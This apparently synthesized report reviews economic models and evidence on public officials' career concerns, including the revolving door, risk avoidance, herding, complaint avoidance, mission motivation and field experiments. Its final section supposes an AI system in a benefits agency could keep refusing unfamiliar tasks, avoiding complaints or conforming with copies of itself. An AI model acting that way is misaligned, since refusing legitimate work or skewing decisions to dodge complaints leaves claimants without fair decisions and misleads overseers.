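The results vary so much that a single verdict on the revolving door is unlikely to be right. *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2025) likewise notes that researchers' conclusions about whether it is desirable depend on which agency they study.

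### Who leaves, what they learn and what they do to be hired

An official with a record of tough enforcement may get a good job for three reasons. Able people may both enforce well and attract offers, hard cases may teach skills that employers need, or the official may have been tough in order to attract an offer. Only the last is a career concern, and most of the evidence does not separate it from the other two.

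In the basic model, comparing the lawyers who leave with those who stay can be misleading about effort. Every lawyer makes the same effort, 0.45 with the usual numbers, because none of them knows their own talent. If law firms hire the 31 percent with the best records, those lawyers' records will be about 2.3 units better than the others' on average, five times what effort adds to anyone's record. That whole gap comes from talent and luck. If the firms hired at random, there would be no gap on average, even if the hope of an offer had made everyone work harder.

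deHaan and colleagues tried to deal with differences in ability by estimating how likely each lawyer was to leave, and their main results survived. They also pointed out that if ability explained everything, all the good lawyers who left should have had tough records, not just those who joined specialist firms. But specialist firms are probably the best judges of an SEC lawyer, and may simply have hired the ablest. The researchers thought that the distinction between ability and effort was not necessarily relevant to policy. It does matter for a decision to close the door. If career concerns produced the effort, closing the door would reduce it. If the firms were only picking out able people, the agency might keep them for longer, or fail to recruit them in the first place.

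Learning is just as hard to rule out. A lawyer who happens to work on a complicated fraud with criminal charges will learn about such cases, and a specialist firm may want that knowledge. Because the SEC does not assign cases at random, we cannot tell from the data whether the lawyer sought the experience or just benefited from it. The patent study is stronger because chance largely determines which applications an examiner sees. It isolates favoritism toward particular firms fairly well but cannot measure how hard examiners would work if they had no prospect of leaving.

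Changes in the law can also help separate these explanations. Emery and Faccio cite research by Tenekedjieva on state insurance commissioners, 38 percent of whom moved to the insurance industry after their term. Those who did had been more lenient beforehand, and oversight was stricter where the law restricted such moves. This suggests that the prospect of an industry job affects commissioners' behavior, although the restrictions may also have attracted different people to the post.

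Fisman, Leder-Luis and colleagues (2025), in *Revolving Door Laws and Political Selection*, found that restrictions change who serves, at least among state legislators. As states introduced them, fewer new candidates ran for office and incumbents became less likely to leave, so more elections went uncontested. The decline in new candidates was particularly strong among independents and moderates. Appointed officials may respond differently, but a study of officials' behavior before and after such a law could easily be comparing two different groups of people.

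A ban can also be broader than necessary. In De Chiara and Schwarz's *A Dynamic Theory of Regulatory Capture* (2020), hiring a former regulator shows others still in office that the firm rewards leniency. In the model, making permission to move depend on what the official reported about the firm is usually better than banning all moves. For instance, a bank examiner might be free to join the bank after reporting serious problems but have to wait after giving it a clean report. An examiner who wanted the job would then have a reason to look for problems, and perhaps to exaggerate them.

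## When does the wish to look able lead to worse decisions?

A career concern can distort what officials decide as well as how hard they work. Holmström examined this problem in the second half of the paper that contains the basic model. Firms often complained that their managers, particularly the younger ones, avoided risk. Existing theory suggested that firms could easily solve this by paying managers a fixed salary and asking them to act in the firm's interest. Holmström objected that the salary cannot stay fixed, because other employers will bid for any manager who starts to look talented. Every project therefore puts the manager's future pay at risk.

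### A good project that reveals too much

Suppose an official at a benefits agency could propose replacing its old computer system. The public gains 1 if the project succeeds and loses 1 if it fails. An able official would succeed 80 percent of the time and a less able one 40 percent. Half of officials are able, but nobody, including the officials themselves, knows which. The project therefore has a 60 percent chance of success and is worth 0.2 on average, so the agency should go ahead.

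Success would raise the estimated probability that the official is able from 50 to 67 percent, and failure would lower it to 25 percent. Weighted by their chances, these two estimates average 50 percent, so the project makes the official's reputation uncertain without changing its expected value.

Whether the official proposes the project depends on how rewards vary with reputation. If each percentage point in the estimate brings the same reward, the official is indifferent and may as well do what is best for the agency. An official who dislikes uncertain pay will not propose the project. Neither will one who would lose the job if the estimate fell below 40 percent, since the project brings a 40 percent risk of dismissal. But an official who needs an estimate above 60 percent to win a promotion has reason to propose it, since the project raises the chance of promotion from zero to 60 percent.

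A cautious official can avoid the project without lying about it, by never proposing it. In Holmström's model, superiors can check any proposal they receive, but they cannot know about projects that officials don't propose. The official can also propose something duller. Another system with a 55 percent chance of success, whoever ran it, would be worth only 0.1 to the public, but its failure would not damage anyone's reputation.

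The problem gets worse if superiors cannot check how promising a proposal is. Suppose a less able official always has a 50 percent chance of success, while an able official's chance varies from project to project, anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, and only the official knows it. The agency wants to go ahead whenever the chance of success exceeds 50 percent. If outsiders expect officials to follow that rule, they will assume an average chance of 75 percent for the projects they see. An official with a 60 percent chance is then more likely to fail than outsiders think, and so will lose reputation on average by going ahead. Only officials with a chance above 75 percent will go ahead. Once outsiders realize this, they assume an average of 87.5 percent, and officials need an even better project. This continues until no project is good enough, even for officials who do not mind risk.

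Holmström compared this to George Akerlof's model of the used car market, in which buyers' suspicions keep good cars from being sold. He also gave reasons to expect a less extreme result. Able people may find better projects, so proposing one is a sign of ability, or they may know their own ability and take risks to prove it.

Greater job security should cure this timidity, but it can also encourage recklessness. For example, able officials might complete a project 30 percent of the time and others 10 percent. The public loses 0.6 on average from the project, but success would raise the official's estimated probability of being able to 75 percent. An official who cannot lose the job but hopes for promotion would want to try it. An agency could remove both distortions only by stopping reputation from affecting the official's future at all, which would also remove the career incentive to work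 hard.

### Copying an earlier decision

After one agency buys a new computer system, officials elsewhere have to decide whether to buy the same one. *Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) shows why managers who care about their reputations may copy an earlier decision even when they have good private information against it.

In their model, ability means good judgment. Suppose the system is equally likely to be good or bad. An able official's private assessment of it is right 80 percent of the time, while a less able official only guesses. Half of officials are able, and again nobody knows which. The model also assumes that two able officials always reach the same assessment, even when it is wrong. As Moreno de Barreda (2011) puts it in the lecture slides *Reputational Herding*, they "observe a piece of the same truth".

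One official, the leader, decides on the basis of a private assessment. Another, the follower, sees the decision but has reached the opposite assessment. If outsiders expect the follower to decide independently, they will estimate the probability that the follower is able as follows, once everyone knows whether the system works:

| Follower's decision | It was right | It was wrong |
|---|---|---|
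| Same as the leader's | 65% | 46% |
| Different from the leader's | 53% | 13% |

The two assessments cancel out, so the follower thinks the system is as likely to be good as bad. The follower's reputation will average 56 percent after copying the leader and 33 percent after disagreeing, so the follower copies. Outsiders can work this out and will stop treating agreement as a sign of ability. Copying then leaves the follower's reputation at 50 percent, which is still better than the 33 percent after an honest disagreement.

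The right-hand column shows the advantage of sharing the blame. When both officials are wrong, outsiders can suppose that the evidence misled two able people, an excuse that isn't available to a follower who is wrong alone. If a hundred agencies decide in turn and all copy the leader, they will be right only 65 percent of the time, and what the other 99 officials knew will go unused.

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that officials may copy each other even without shared blame. If able officials make their mistakes independently, the follower's reputation is 62 percent after a right decision and 29 percent after a wrong one, whatever the leader did. Suppose everyone initially thought the system was 60 percent likely to be good, and the leader bought it. A follower with an unfavorable assessment still thinks it is 60 percent likely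 to be good, so buying is more likely to look right than refusing. But buying leaves the public worse off on average if a good system gains 1 and a bad one loses 2.

Sharing the blame matters more when officials have some private idea of their own ability. With the same numbers and an even chance that the system is good, a follower who sees a 60 percent chance of being able would disagree with the leader if able officials' mistakes were independent, but would copy the leader if those mistakes were shared. A follower who puts that chance above 67 percent would disagree either way. Some less confident officials would then contradict the leader just to look confident, which Ottaviani and Sørensen call "antiherding".

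Evidence that people copy others in order to look able is hard to find. Bikhchandani and Sharma (2001), in *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets*, point out that most studies measure only whether investors make similar decisions. Investors may do so because they read the same news, or because they think other investors know something they don't, and the second reason would apply even if they were investing their own money. States that adopt the same program may likewise be learning from each other. In one respect the theory suits government better than the stock market, because it assumes that latecomers pay the same price as the leader, whereas a share's price rises as more investors buy it.

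Safer tenure should reduce copying for the sake of reputation, because being wrong alone does less harm to an official's career. A longer career also gives officials time to learn how good their judgment is, which should make them more willing to disagree, and perhaps too willing. But safer tenure would not stop officials from copying others they believe are better informed.

### Keeping complaints quiet

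*Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior* (Leaver 2009) added a company with a stake in the decision. A squawk is a public complaint. George Hilton coined the phrase "minimal squawk" in 1972 for regulators who pacified companies in the hope of working for them. The regulators in Leaver's model care instead about their reputation with professional colleagues or employers outside the industry, and they also want to do their job well.

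In one example, a state commissioner regulates an electricity company whose costs are equally likely to be low or high. Only the company knows which. If costs are low, the commissioner should be tough and open a review to cut the company's rates. If they are high, the commissioner should be generous and leave the rates alone. The commissioner has a private estimate of the costs, which is right 90 percent of the time for an able commissioner and 60 percent for a less able one. Half of commissioners are able, and in this model each commissioner knows whether they are able.

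The company announces that it will publicize any tough decision that turns out to be a mistake and otherwise keep quiet, even about a generous decision it did not deserve. Outsiders can therefore tell whether a tough decision was right by whether the company complains, but they cannot tell whether a generous one was.

Suppose outsiders expect all commissioners to follow their own estimates of costs. They will then put the probability that a commissioner is able at 60 percent after a tough decision that was right, 20 percent after a tough decision that was wrong, and 50 percent after a generous decision. An able commissioner who thinks costs are low can expect an average reputation of 56 percent from being tough, which is better than being generous. A less able commissioner who thinks costs are low can expect only 44 percent from being tough, and so has a reason to be generous instead.

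Less able commissioners still get some satisfaction from making the right decision, and a tough decision is more likely to be right when they think costs are low. They start making generous decisions in these cases, to hide their lack of ability, only if having a perfect reputation rather than the worst possible one is worth more than about 3.3 times the satisfaction of one right decision. Even then, they do so only some of the time, because if they always did, every tough commissioner would look able, and the less able would want to be tough too. With these numbers, they never make generous decisions in more than about 13 percent of the cases in which they think costs are low, however much they care about their reputation.

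The company gets this favorable treatment without offering a bribe or a job, but only because complaints are one-sided. If outsiders learned about every mistake, or about none, all commissioners would follow their estimates. Leaver therefore suggested helping consumers expose decisions that were too generous, and using independent audits to publicize good decisions as well as bad ones.

Longer terms should help too. Leaver assumed that commissioners enjoy having made a good decision for as long as they remain in office, and benefit from their reputation afterward. For a term of T years, the weight on reputation relative to satisfaction is then

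δ^(T+1) / (1 − δ^(T+1))

If δ is 0.9 per year, the weight is 1.44 for a four-year term and 0.92 for a six-year term. Commissioners with longer terms should therefore open more reviews when costs are low.

### The test on electricity regulators

Leaver compared this prediction with that of a rival model, in which companies bribe commissioners to be generous. A long relationship builds the trust that bribery requires, so the rival model predicts fewer reviews under longer terms when costs are low.

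Leaver (2007), an earlier version of the paper, describes the test in detail. The sample was 99 privately owned electricity companies in 39 states, observed each year from 1982 to 1990. Each company served households in only one state, so Leaver could match it to one commission. She recorded the length of commissioners' terms under state law and whether each company faced a new rate review that year. She used recent changes in a company's operating costs to gauge whether commissioners were likely to think its costs were low.

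Five states changed the length of their commissioners' terms during the period, and the average term in those states fell from 6.6 years to 4.8. The share of companies facing a new review fell from 64 to 5 percent in those states and from 57 to 24 percent in states that kept long terms. The difference between these declines, about 26 percentage points, was significant only at the 10 percent level.

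Leaver then controlled statistically for the companies' finances, the commissions' other rules, and conditions in each state. In her preferred estimate, extending the term from five to six years raised the yearly chance of a review by about 6 percentage points on average. The increase was 12 points for companies whose costs had fallen the most and zero for those whose costs had risen the most. The squawk model predicts this pattern, although 12 points is a lot for one extra year. In the example above, even an unlimited concern for reputation would lower the chance of a tough decision by only about 7 points when commissioners think costs are low. A wider gap in ability would allow a larger effect.

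An extra year was also associated with household electricity prices 0.067 cents lower per kilowatt-hour. Leaver put the saving at about $20 a year for an average household, but this assumes annual use of almost 31,000 kilowatt-hours, which is far too high for electricity alone and may include other fuels. At a more realistic 9,000 kilowatt-hours, the saving would be about $6.

Leaver rejected the capture model because longer terms never reduced the chance of a review in her estimates. However, this counts only against the version in which long terms make bribery easier. If commissioners were lenient because they hoped for a job with the company, short terms could make them more lenient, just as in the squawk model. Leaver set this possibility aside because laws had by then largely stopped commissioners from taking such jobs. She also acknowledged that commissioners might be open to bribes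 and companies might just find it cheaper to complain.

### Could something else explain the result?

States that choose long terms may differ in other ways that affect reviews. At the outset, the states that changed their terms were similar to those that kept long ones, differing significantly on only two of the 14 characteristics Leaver compared, one of which was whether commissioners were appointed. She also compared companies with themselves over time, which removes any permanent difference between states. Longer terms still went with more reviews, but the additional effect when costs were falling was not statistically significant in the simplest of these comparisons. This method cannot rule out the effects of other changes a state made when it shortened its terms. Only five states changed their terms, including Pennsylvania, which cut them from ten years to five in 1986, so one unusual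 state could affect the results a lot.

A more basic problem is that the records did not consistently show who had asked for a review. Companies ask for reviews when they want to raise their rates. Fremeth and Holburn (2010), in *Information Asymmetries and Regulatory Decision Costs*, counted 947 rate increases and 218 decreases from formal reviews of electricity companies between 1980 and 2000. Many of the reviews in Leaver's data were therefore probably not tough decisions. Leaver replied that if longer terms had mainly led companies to ask for more increases, prices would have been higher under longer terms, but they were lower.

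The price evidence does not show whether commissioners with longer terms were less worried about their reputation or just more experienced. Fremeth and Holburn found that agencies with more experienced commissioners were more likely to cut rates or refuse increases. Their explanation was that gathering evidence gets easier as commissioners get to know the companies.

Leaver had two replies to this objection. First, she controlled for experience, measured roughly by how many companies the commission had reviewed the previous year, and the additional effect of longer terms when costs were falling became stronger. Second, she looked at eleven states that shortened their terms, some before 1982. Reviews dropped by about 20 percentage points at once, whereas a loss of experience should have reduced them gradually. The second reply is stronger, but a legislature that shortens terms may also replace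 the commissioners or put pressure on them. Leaver recognized that the cleanest test would be to follow individual commissioners and compare those with equal experience but different amounts of time left in office.

The evidence for her proposal to give consumers a stronger voice is mixed. Fremeth, Holburn and Spiller (2013), in *The Impact of Consumer Advocates on Regulatory Policy in the Electric Utility Sector*, found that companies faced fewer rate reviews in states with official consumer advocates. This could mean that advocates made commissioners softer, or that companies expecting opposition asked for fewer increases. This ambiguity is another reason to be careful about using the number of reviews to measure toughness.

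If Leaver's explanation is right, moderately longer terms should make regulators less afraid of complaints. She did not recommend jobs for life, because very long terms could make bribery worthwhile where it had not been before. She thought agencies could also appoint more career civil servants who are close to retirement and so have less need to impress a future employer.

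## How can ambition be told apart from commitment to the mission?

Leaver's suggestion that agencies appoint people close to retirement assumes that these appointees will still work hard once they have no future employer to impress. Whether they do depends on why they worked hard before. A Justice Department lawyer who stays late to win a case may be building a reputation, or may believe that the defendant broke the law and should be held accountable, and the court record would be the same in both cases.

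Intrinsic motivation means caring about the result of the work, apart from pay or reputation. The idea is much older than career concerns models. According to *Bureaucracy and Development*, the sociologist Max Weber thought that officials accepted a duty to the purpose of their office in exchange for secure tenure. Such officials could be as single-minded as ambitious ones.

Suppose the two motives simply add up, and the lawyer gets satisfaction worth m from each unit of performance. Effort in the two-period model then satisfies

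ψ'(a*) = δλ + m

With the usual numbers and an m of 0.3, effort is 0.75, of which the career concern supplies 0.45. An observer who sees only the total cannot tell how much of it comes from the career concern. If the lawyer's career prospects disappeared and effort fell to 0.3, the observer could infer the career concern's share from the drop of 0.45.

The motives can also affect each other, because outsiders may not know how devoted a lawyer is. Suppose m varies between lawyers with a variance of 0.5 and is unrelated to talent. A good record may then reflect devotion, so a law firm with no use for devotion to public enforcement puts a weight of 0.4 on the record instead of 0.5, and the career part of effort falls to 0.36. The lawyer's own agency would also benefit from the devotion in the lawyer's next post, so it puts a weight of 0.6 on the record, and the career part rises to 0.54.

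### Agencies that attract believers

Besley and Ghatak built a model of intrinsic motivation that leaves reputation out. An official's effort is the probability that a project succeeds, and it costs a²/2. The employer values success at V. The official values it at m, which is larger when the two share a mission, and may also receive a bonus b for it. The official therefore chooses

a = b + m

The employer keeps V − b from each success. If the official has no attractive job elsewhere, the employer does best with a bonus of

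b = (V − m) / 2

or no bonus if the official cares at least as much as the employer does. When V is 0.6, an official who is indifferent to the mission gets a bonus of 0.3 and makes an effort of 0.3. An official with an m of 0.2 gets a bonus of only 0.2 but makes an effort of 0.4. A larger bonus would make either of them work harder, yet a researcher comparing agencies would find the hardest work where bonuses were smallest.

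Employers and staff who can choose each other freely end up sorted by mission, because they produce more when they agree on it. For example, teachers who favor a religious curriculum join schools that offer one, and religious and secular schools both get more out of their staff than they would under a compromise curriculum imposed by the government. As evidence, Besley and Ghatak cite studies finding that for-profit hospitals use performance bonuses for managers more than nonprofit hospitals do. This fits their model, but it also fits Tirole's explanation for weak performance pay, since a nonprofit hospital's goals may be harder to measure.

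In the model, agencies have another reason to refuse new work. Apart from the fixed wage, the employer's expected gain is (V + m)²/4, so a change is worth making only if it raises V + m. A new method that raises V from 0.6 to 0.65 but lowers m from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces the gain from 0.16 to 0.14. An FBI staffed by people who joined to solve kidnappings could turn down drug enforcement for this reason, even if none of them considered their careers.

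### Why an agency might want biased staff

Prendergast (2007), in *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats*, argued that an agency should not want staff who share its goals exactly. Many officials make decisions about clients, such as patients, taxpayers or people applying for benefits, and getting the facts right takes effort. An official who cares about clients will make that effort if clients benefit from accurate decisions. In an example from a 2004 draft of the paper, a heart patient wants bypass surgery only if it is necessary, so the best doctor is one who cares a great deal about patients.

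Taxpayers are different, because those who cheat have the most to lose from an investigation. Suppose an investigation costs an honest taxpayer 1 and a cheat 3, and half of taxpayers cheat. If inspectors choose whom to investigate with 90 percent accuracy instead of 60 percent, the average taxpayer is worse off by 0.3. An inspector who sympathizes with taxpayers therefore has a reason to be less careful, while one who dislikes them has a reason to be more careful. Complaints strengthen the case for hostile staff, because people report the mistakes that hurt them but not others, and so can benefit from a careless official.

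An agency may not attract the bias it wants. In the 2004 draft, if people disagree strongly enough about how to treat clients, the job attracts people with extreme views on both sides and deters moderates. An immigration office could end up with some staff who want to keep everyone out and others who want to let everyone in. Stronger financial incentives make each employee work harder but also attract people who care less about the work.

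Bias makes commitment even easier to confuse with ambition. An inspector who dislikes tax cheats would spend the day pursuing them and give little time to honest people who need help with their forms. An inspector who hopes a big fraud case will lead to a promotion would do the same.

### Where the two accounts part

The accounts make different predictions about what happens when an official's situation changes:

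| Change | The official wants to look able | The official believes in the work |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion becomes impossible | Effort falls, unless other employers are watching | Effort stays the same |
| Retirement nears | Effort fades | Effort stays the same |
| The agency's mission changes | Effort moves to the new task once outsiders judge people by it | Effort falls until the agency recruits people who share the new mission |

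In practice, these predictions separate the two motives less cleanly. A committed official may want a promotion because a higher post offers more chances to do good, and may lose motivation without one. An ambitious official may hope for a seat on a company's board after retirement. A new mission usually comes with new leaders, who also change who gets promoted. Differences between officials with and without career prospects may just reflect the kinds of people in each group. The best evidence comes from changes that alter one motive for people who already have the job.

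### When officials' prospects change

The Indian Administrative Service, whose officers run state and federal government departments, provided such a change. Officers need at least 30 years of service to qualify for the top pay grade, and most join between the ages of 21 and 30. Until 1998 they had to retire at 58, so anyone who joined at 28 or older could not reach the top grade. That grade pays about 25 percent more than the one below, and an officer's pension depends on the last grade reached.

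In *The Glittering Prizes*, Bertrand, Burgess and colleagues (2019) asked politicians, journalists, business groups, civil society organizations and other officials to rate the effectiveness of officers they knew from 1 to 5. They collected 17,753 ratings of 1,472 officers in 14 states in 2012 and 2013. They compared officers who had joined in the same state and year, adjusting for exam results, education and background. Among officers who joined before 1998, those who entered at 30 scored about 3 percent lower than those who entered at 22, or roughly 0.1 standard deviations.

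In 1998 the government raised the retirement age to 60, which put the top grade within reach of people who joined at 28 or 29. Compared with younger entrants, people in this age group who joined after the reform scored 0.34 points better than those who joined before it. This looks like ambition, but two other results fit that explanation less well. First, officers who joined at 30 or older still could not reach the top grade, yet their effectiveness scores rose by 0.24 points, an estimate too imprecise to distinguish from either zero or 0.34. Their honesty scores rose by 0.60, which is statistically significant and more than the gain for the group whose prospects had improved. Second, among officers who joined after the reform, older entrants scored slightly better than younger ones, whereas equal prospects would explain only why they caught up.

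The ratings from before and after the reform cover different people, so a change in who applied could have affected them. Suspensions offer a better test because Bertrand and colleagues could follow the same officers from year to year. About 1 percent of officers were under suspension in a typical year. After 1998 the risk of suspension fell more for those who had entered at an older age, even among officers who had joined under the old rules. Being able to retire later presumably did not make these officers believe in their work, so this is the study's best evidence for a career motive. But the result is significant only at the 10 percent level, and politicians sometimes suspend officers for refusing to go along with corruption.

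The researchers also tested whether committed officers responded less to the reform. They used whether an officer had ranked higher in training than in the entrance exam as a rough measure of intrinsic motivation, and found that it made no difference to the response.

Deserranno, Kastrau and León-Ciliotta (2025), in *Promotions and Productivity*, worked with Sierra Leone's health ministry on a field experiment that changed the promotion rule for community health workers. The study covered 372 local health units and surveyed 2,009 of these part-time workers, who visit households to give basic care and advice. When a unit's supervisor leaves, one of the workers is promoted to replace them. The head of the unit had previously chosen whom to promote, and only about half of the workers thought the choice rewarded merit. In a random half of the units, the ministry promised to base promotions on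 the number and length of workers' visits. The share of workers in those units who thought the system rewarded merit rose to 80 percent.

Ten months later, households in those units reported 22 percent more visits over the previous six months, about 8.2 instead of 6.7. The response was larger where a promotion was more likely. Workers ranked in the top three by their supervisor made 2.3 extra visits, and the others made about 1. Workers whose supervisor was within five years of retirement made 3.5 extra visits, compared with 1.3 elsewhere, although this difference was only weakly significant. If workers had responded only because they learned from the announcement that the ministry cared about visits, they would have had no reason to respond more when their supervisor was close to retirement.

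The hope of promotion clearly motivated these workers, but it was closer to an explicit incentive than to a career concern, because the ministry said in advance which results would count.

Deserranno and colleagues also told workers in a random half of the units how much supervisors earned. Among workers who had underestimated this pay, the news increased visits by 23 percent under the new promotion rule, as ambition would predict, but reduced them by 27 percent under the old rule. Neither ambition nor commitment explains the fall, since higher pay for supervisors should not change either kind of worker's effort when hard work cannot earn a promotion. The researchers suggested that workers resented a large pay gap in a system that did not reward performance. This result is somewhat weaker because they had not planned in advance to separate workers by their initial guesses. Taking away an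 official's prospects may therefore reduce effort through resentment as well as lost ambition.

### When the mission or the recruits change

*Mission Motivation and Public Sector Performance* (Khan 2023) reports an experiment in Pakistan that tried to strengthen workers' belief in their work without changing their career prospects. It studied community health workers in 710 communities in Haripur district. They were full-time public employees with secure jobs and flat pay, and managers did not check whether they made the required monthly visit to each household. One group watched a video in which the district's health officer described the mission, and discussed it in three monthly sessions. Another could earn a bonus of up to 2.9 percent of salary for visits, and a third group got both. Khan then surveyed ten random households in each community every month.

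| Group | Households visited in a month | Other duties, compared with no program |
|---|---|---|
| No program | 35.3% | – |
| Mission training | 41.0% | 0.125 standard deviations better |
| Bonus | 45.0% | No detectable change |
| Both | 42.4% | 0.135 standard deviations better |

The other duties included checkups for pregnant women and children and advice on preventing disease. Workers with only a bonus put their extra effort into the task that paid. Those who had the training did more of every task, and more children in their communities received vaccinations. Besley and Ghatak's formula adds the effects of the bonus and the motivation, so workers with both should have reached about 51 percent of households, but they reached only 42 percent. Khan attributes the gap to these workers giving up some of the bonus to spend longer with mothers and children and to reach more distant homes.

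Several results count against the idea that the training worked through workers' career concerns. It could have done so because a boss explained on video what mattered, much as Tirole thought leaders make one task stand out, and workers might have concluded that the health officer would now judge them by that task. But the training did not change workers' beliefs about whether anyone was monitoring them, and it worked equally well in private sessions and in groups. Trained workers also felt that their own aims were closer to the organization's, and a year later they were more willing to put in effort for their job in a task designed to measure altruism. Secure jobs and flat pay also left workers with less to gain from impressing anyone, though Khan did not vary their chances of promotion. The published version, *Mission Motivation and Public Sector Performance* (Khan 2025), reports the same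 broad improvement in visits, other duties and children's health.

The Pakistani workers who came to care more about their mission spread their effort more widely, unlike the single-minded officials in the career models. This may be because their mission was children's health rather than any particular activity. People committed to a narrower goal might not spread their effort as widely.

Besley and Ghatak's theory also predicts that people's reasons for joining an agency affect how it performs. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) tests whether an appeal to ambition attracts the wrong people. When Zambia's government recruited health workers for a new post, posters in some districts listed helping the community as the main benefit. Posters in other districts listed career advancement and named doctors and nurses as future colleagues. Once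 hired, all recruits heard the same things about their prospects and trained together for a year. Any later difference between the two groups should therefore come from who applied and who was hired.

*Do-Gooders and Go-Getters* (Ashraf, Bandiera and Lee, 2015), an earlier version of the study, reports that those recruited through the career posters made 29 percent more household visits and held twice as many community meetings. Ashraf, Bandiera and Lee (2014) also found that these recruits were just as likely to stay in their posts for the first 18 months, which addresses the fear that ambitious people soon move on.

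This is evidence against the view that public service should avoid attracting ambitious people, but it does not show why those people worked harder. They may have been more able, as the researchers concluded, or they may have responded more strongly to career prospects that both groups had. The design holds the prospects constant, but not how much each recruit cared about them. The study does show that career prospects can improve an agency's work even if they never change anyone's behavior on the job. A comparison of ambitious and unambitious officials will therefore tend to overstate the effect of ambition on effort.

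### Judges with secure tenure

Judges are probably the closest human example of officials with no career to advance. Those on US state supreme courts have almost no chance of promotion to the federal Supreme Court, and most keep their jobs until they retire unless they lose an election. In *Intrinsic Motivation in Public Service*, Ash and MacLeod (2015) studied how these judges responded when their working conditions improved. Depending on the state, a new intermediate court took over part of their caseload, election demands weakened, or salaries rose. The judges wrote better-researched opinions, which other judges cited more often.

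Someone who worked only to get a better job would have had little reason to use the extra time this way. The effects were strongest where judges had more freedom to choose their cases, which also suggests that they did the work because they cared about it. An earlier version, Ash and MacLeod (2014), reports that performance fell when judges faced reelection, probably because campaigning takes time. The wish to keep office therefore seems to have taken effort away from these judges' work, whereas in Alesina and Tabellini's model it makes a politician work harder.

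The judges may still have wanted to look able, however. Citations come from other judges, whose respect may matter to someone with no further promotion to hope for, as Alesina and Tabellini suggested of Greenspan. The evidence therefore shows that officials can do good work without the prospect of a better job, but not that they would do it if nobody were judging their work.

Officials with secure tenure can still have career concerns. US federal judges serve for life, but a district judge may hope for a seat on an appeals court, and an appeals judge for one on the Supreme Court. *The Behavior of Federal Judges* calls those with a realistic chance "auditioners" and examines whether they change their decisions to improve that chance. In the model in *Careerist judges and the appeals process* (Levy 2005), judges who want to show that they interpret the law correctly contradict earlier decisions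 too often, because an appeal then gives them a chance to have their judgment confirmed. If this is right, judges with no hope of promotion should follow precedent more closely than auditioners of similar ability.

Lifetime tenure protects judges from political pressure but "creates problems of its own" (Choi, Gulati and Posner 2011, *The Law and Policy of Judicial Retirement*). When career concerns don't influence judges, their own values matter more, and so does the way they are chosen. In the 2014 version of their paper, Ash and MacLeod found that judges who had won nonpartisan elections seemed to care more about the quality of their work than those who had won partisan ones.

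### How much careers explain, and for whom

The Sierra Leone experiment allows a rough estimate of how much work a career motive produces. If promotion gave workers no incentive under the old rule, it would account for 1.5 of the 8.2 visits under the new one, or 18 percent. But half of the workers already thought that the old system rewarded merit. If instead the new rule affected only the roughly 30 percent of workers whose opinion of the system it changed, each of them would have made about five extra visits, and the hope of promotion would explain more than half of the visits made by a worker who believed in the system. The true share is probably between these two estimates, so careers matter a lot in this setting, but much of the work would happen without them.

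Findings about health workers like these may not apply to senior officials. Researchers can count household visits, but the head of a ministry produces nothing comparable to count, and no government is likely to randomize the promotion prospects of its top civil servants. Seniority also has opposing effects in the career models, because officials' reputations become harder to change but their remaining promotions are worth more.

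The Indian study is the only one of these experiments and reforms that concerns people who run departments, and a 3 percent difference in ratings is small. That difference probably understates the career motive, because officers who could not reach the top grade could still win earlier promotions, and because the ratings reflected years of reputation as well as recent work. The estimate is best read as the effect of losing the chance at one major promotion late in a career, rather than of having no career incentives at all.

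The same ratings offer a rare check on whether ambition narrows what senior officials do. If officers with a chance of the top grade had concentrated on looking effective and neglected their other duties, they should have scored higher on effectiveness and lower on something else, such as honesty or concern for the poor. Before the reform, younger entrants scored at least as well as older ones on all five measures, so the study provides no evidence that ambition led these officers to sacrifice one duty for another. The scores could still miss a trade-off, because raters who think well of an officer may give high marks for everything.

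## Which agency behaviors would disappear in an AI system with no career?

Even judges with no hope of promotion may care what other judges think of them, so it is hard to find human officials with no career concerns. An AI system might have none. Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI system to decide claims, and the system has no stake in its next assignment or in anyone's opinion of it. Real products may not fit this assumption, but it lets us remove career concerns from the models and ask which behaviors would disappear.

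Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, described systems close to this definition. He proposed thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services that each perform a bounded task on request, rather than as one agent with its own goals. His main example is machine translation. Translation may require extensive knowledge of chemistry, history and human motives, but the task ends with the translated sentence, and gaining money or influence would not help with it. Drexler argued that such services could together provide everything people want from advanced AI, including developing new services.

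His account of incentives mostly supports the definition. Developers often train AI systems by reinforcement learning, which scores a system's attempts at a task and makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Researchers call the score a reward, but Drexler pointed out that it is a training signal, which the finished system need not value as an official values a salary. A system also doesn't necessarily pursue anything beyond its immediate task. It may not even have a record of its own, since a carmaker, for example, can pool the experience of thousands of self-driving cars and send them all the same update.

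Drexler did not think every AI system would be like this. People could build systems with open-ended goals, such as making as much money as possible, and groups of services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. He was also arguing against a theory of AI as a rational agent, whereas the economists' career models were about people. Neither he nor the economists combined the two, so the combination and the conclusions that follow are this report's inferences.

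### What the models need

Career concerns models rest on four assumptions, and the system lacks at least two of them:

- Talent is uncertain. This is still true, because an agency that buys a system to decide disability claims does not know how well it will handle unusual cases.
- Effort is costly to the person who makes it. Computing power costs money, but the agency or the supplier pays for it, and nothing in the definition makes work a burden to the system.
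- An audience controls future rewards. Managers can still judge the system and replace it, but by definition it has no stake in what they decide.
- The official cares about the future. By definition, the system does not care about its own.

The last assumption alone removes the career incentive. The lawyer's effort satisfies ψ'(a*) = δλ, so if δ is zero, even a record that reveals talent perfectly has no effect on effort.

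*Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025), by contrast, models AI agents that compete for paid work much as economists model human workers, with hidden abilities, reputations, and actions that are costly to them. That could be reasonable for an agent whose owner has set it up to earn money, but such an agent is a different kind of system from the one defined here.

### Six behaviors without a career

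A behavior would disappear without a career only if nothing else would cause it. The table applies this test to six behaviors that the models explain.

| Behavior | Assumption it rests on | Cause that could remain | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early-career overwork | A good record now raises pay for years | None in the models | Goes |
| Fixation on one mission | Outsiders judge talent only by the task they expect the official to pursue | The agency measures one task better than another | Stays |
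| Refusal of unfamiliar tasks | Officials do not know how able they will look | Managers want to protect the agency | May stay |
| Avoidance of complaints | A public mistake damages the official's reputation | The agency scores the system by complaints | May stay |
| Conformity | Being wrong alone looks worse than being wrong together | Several agencies use copies of one system | May stay |
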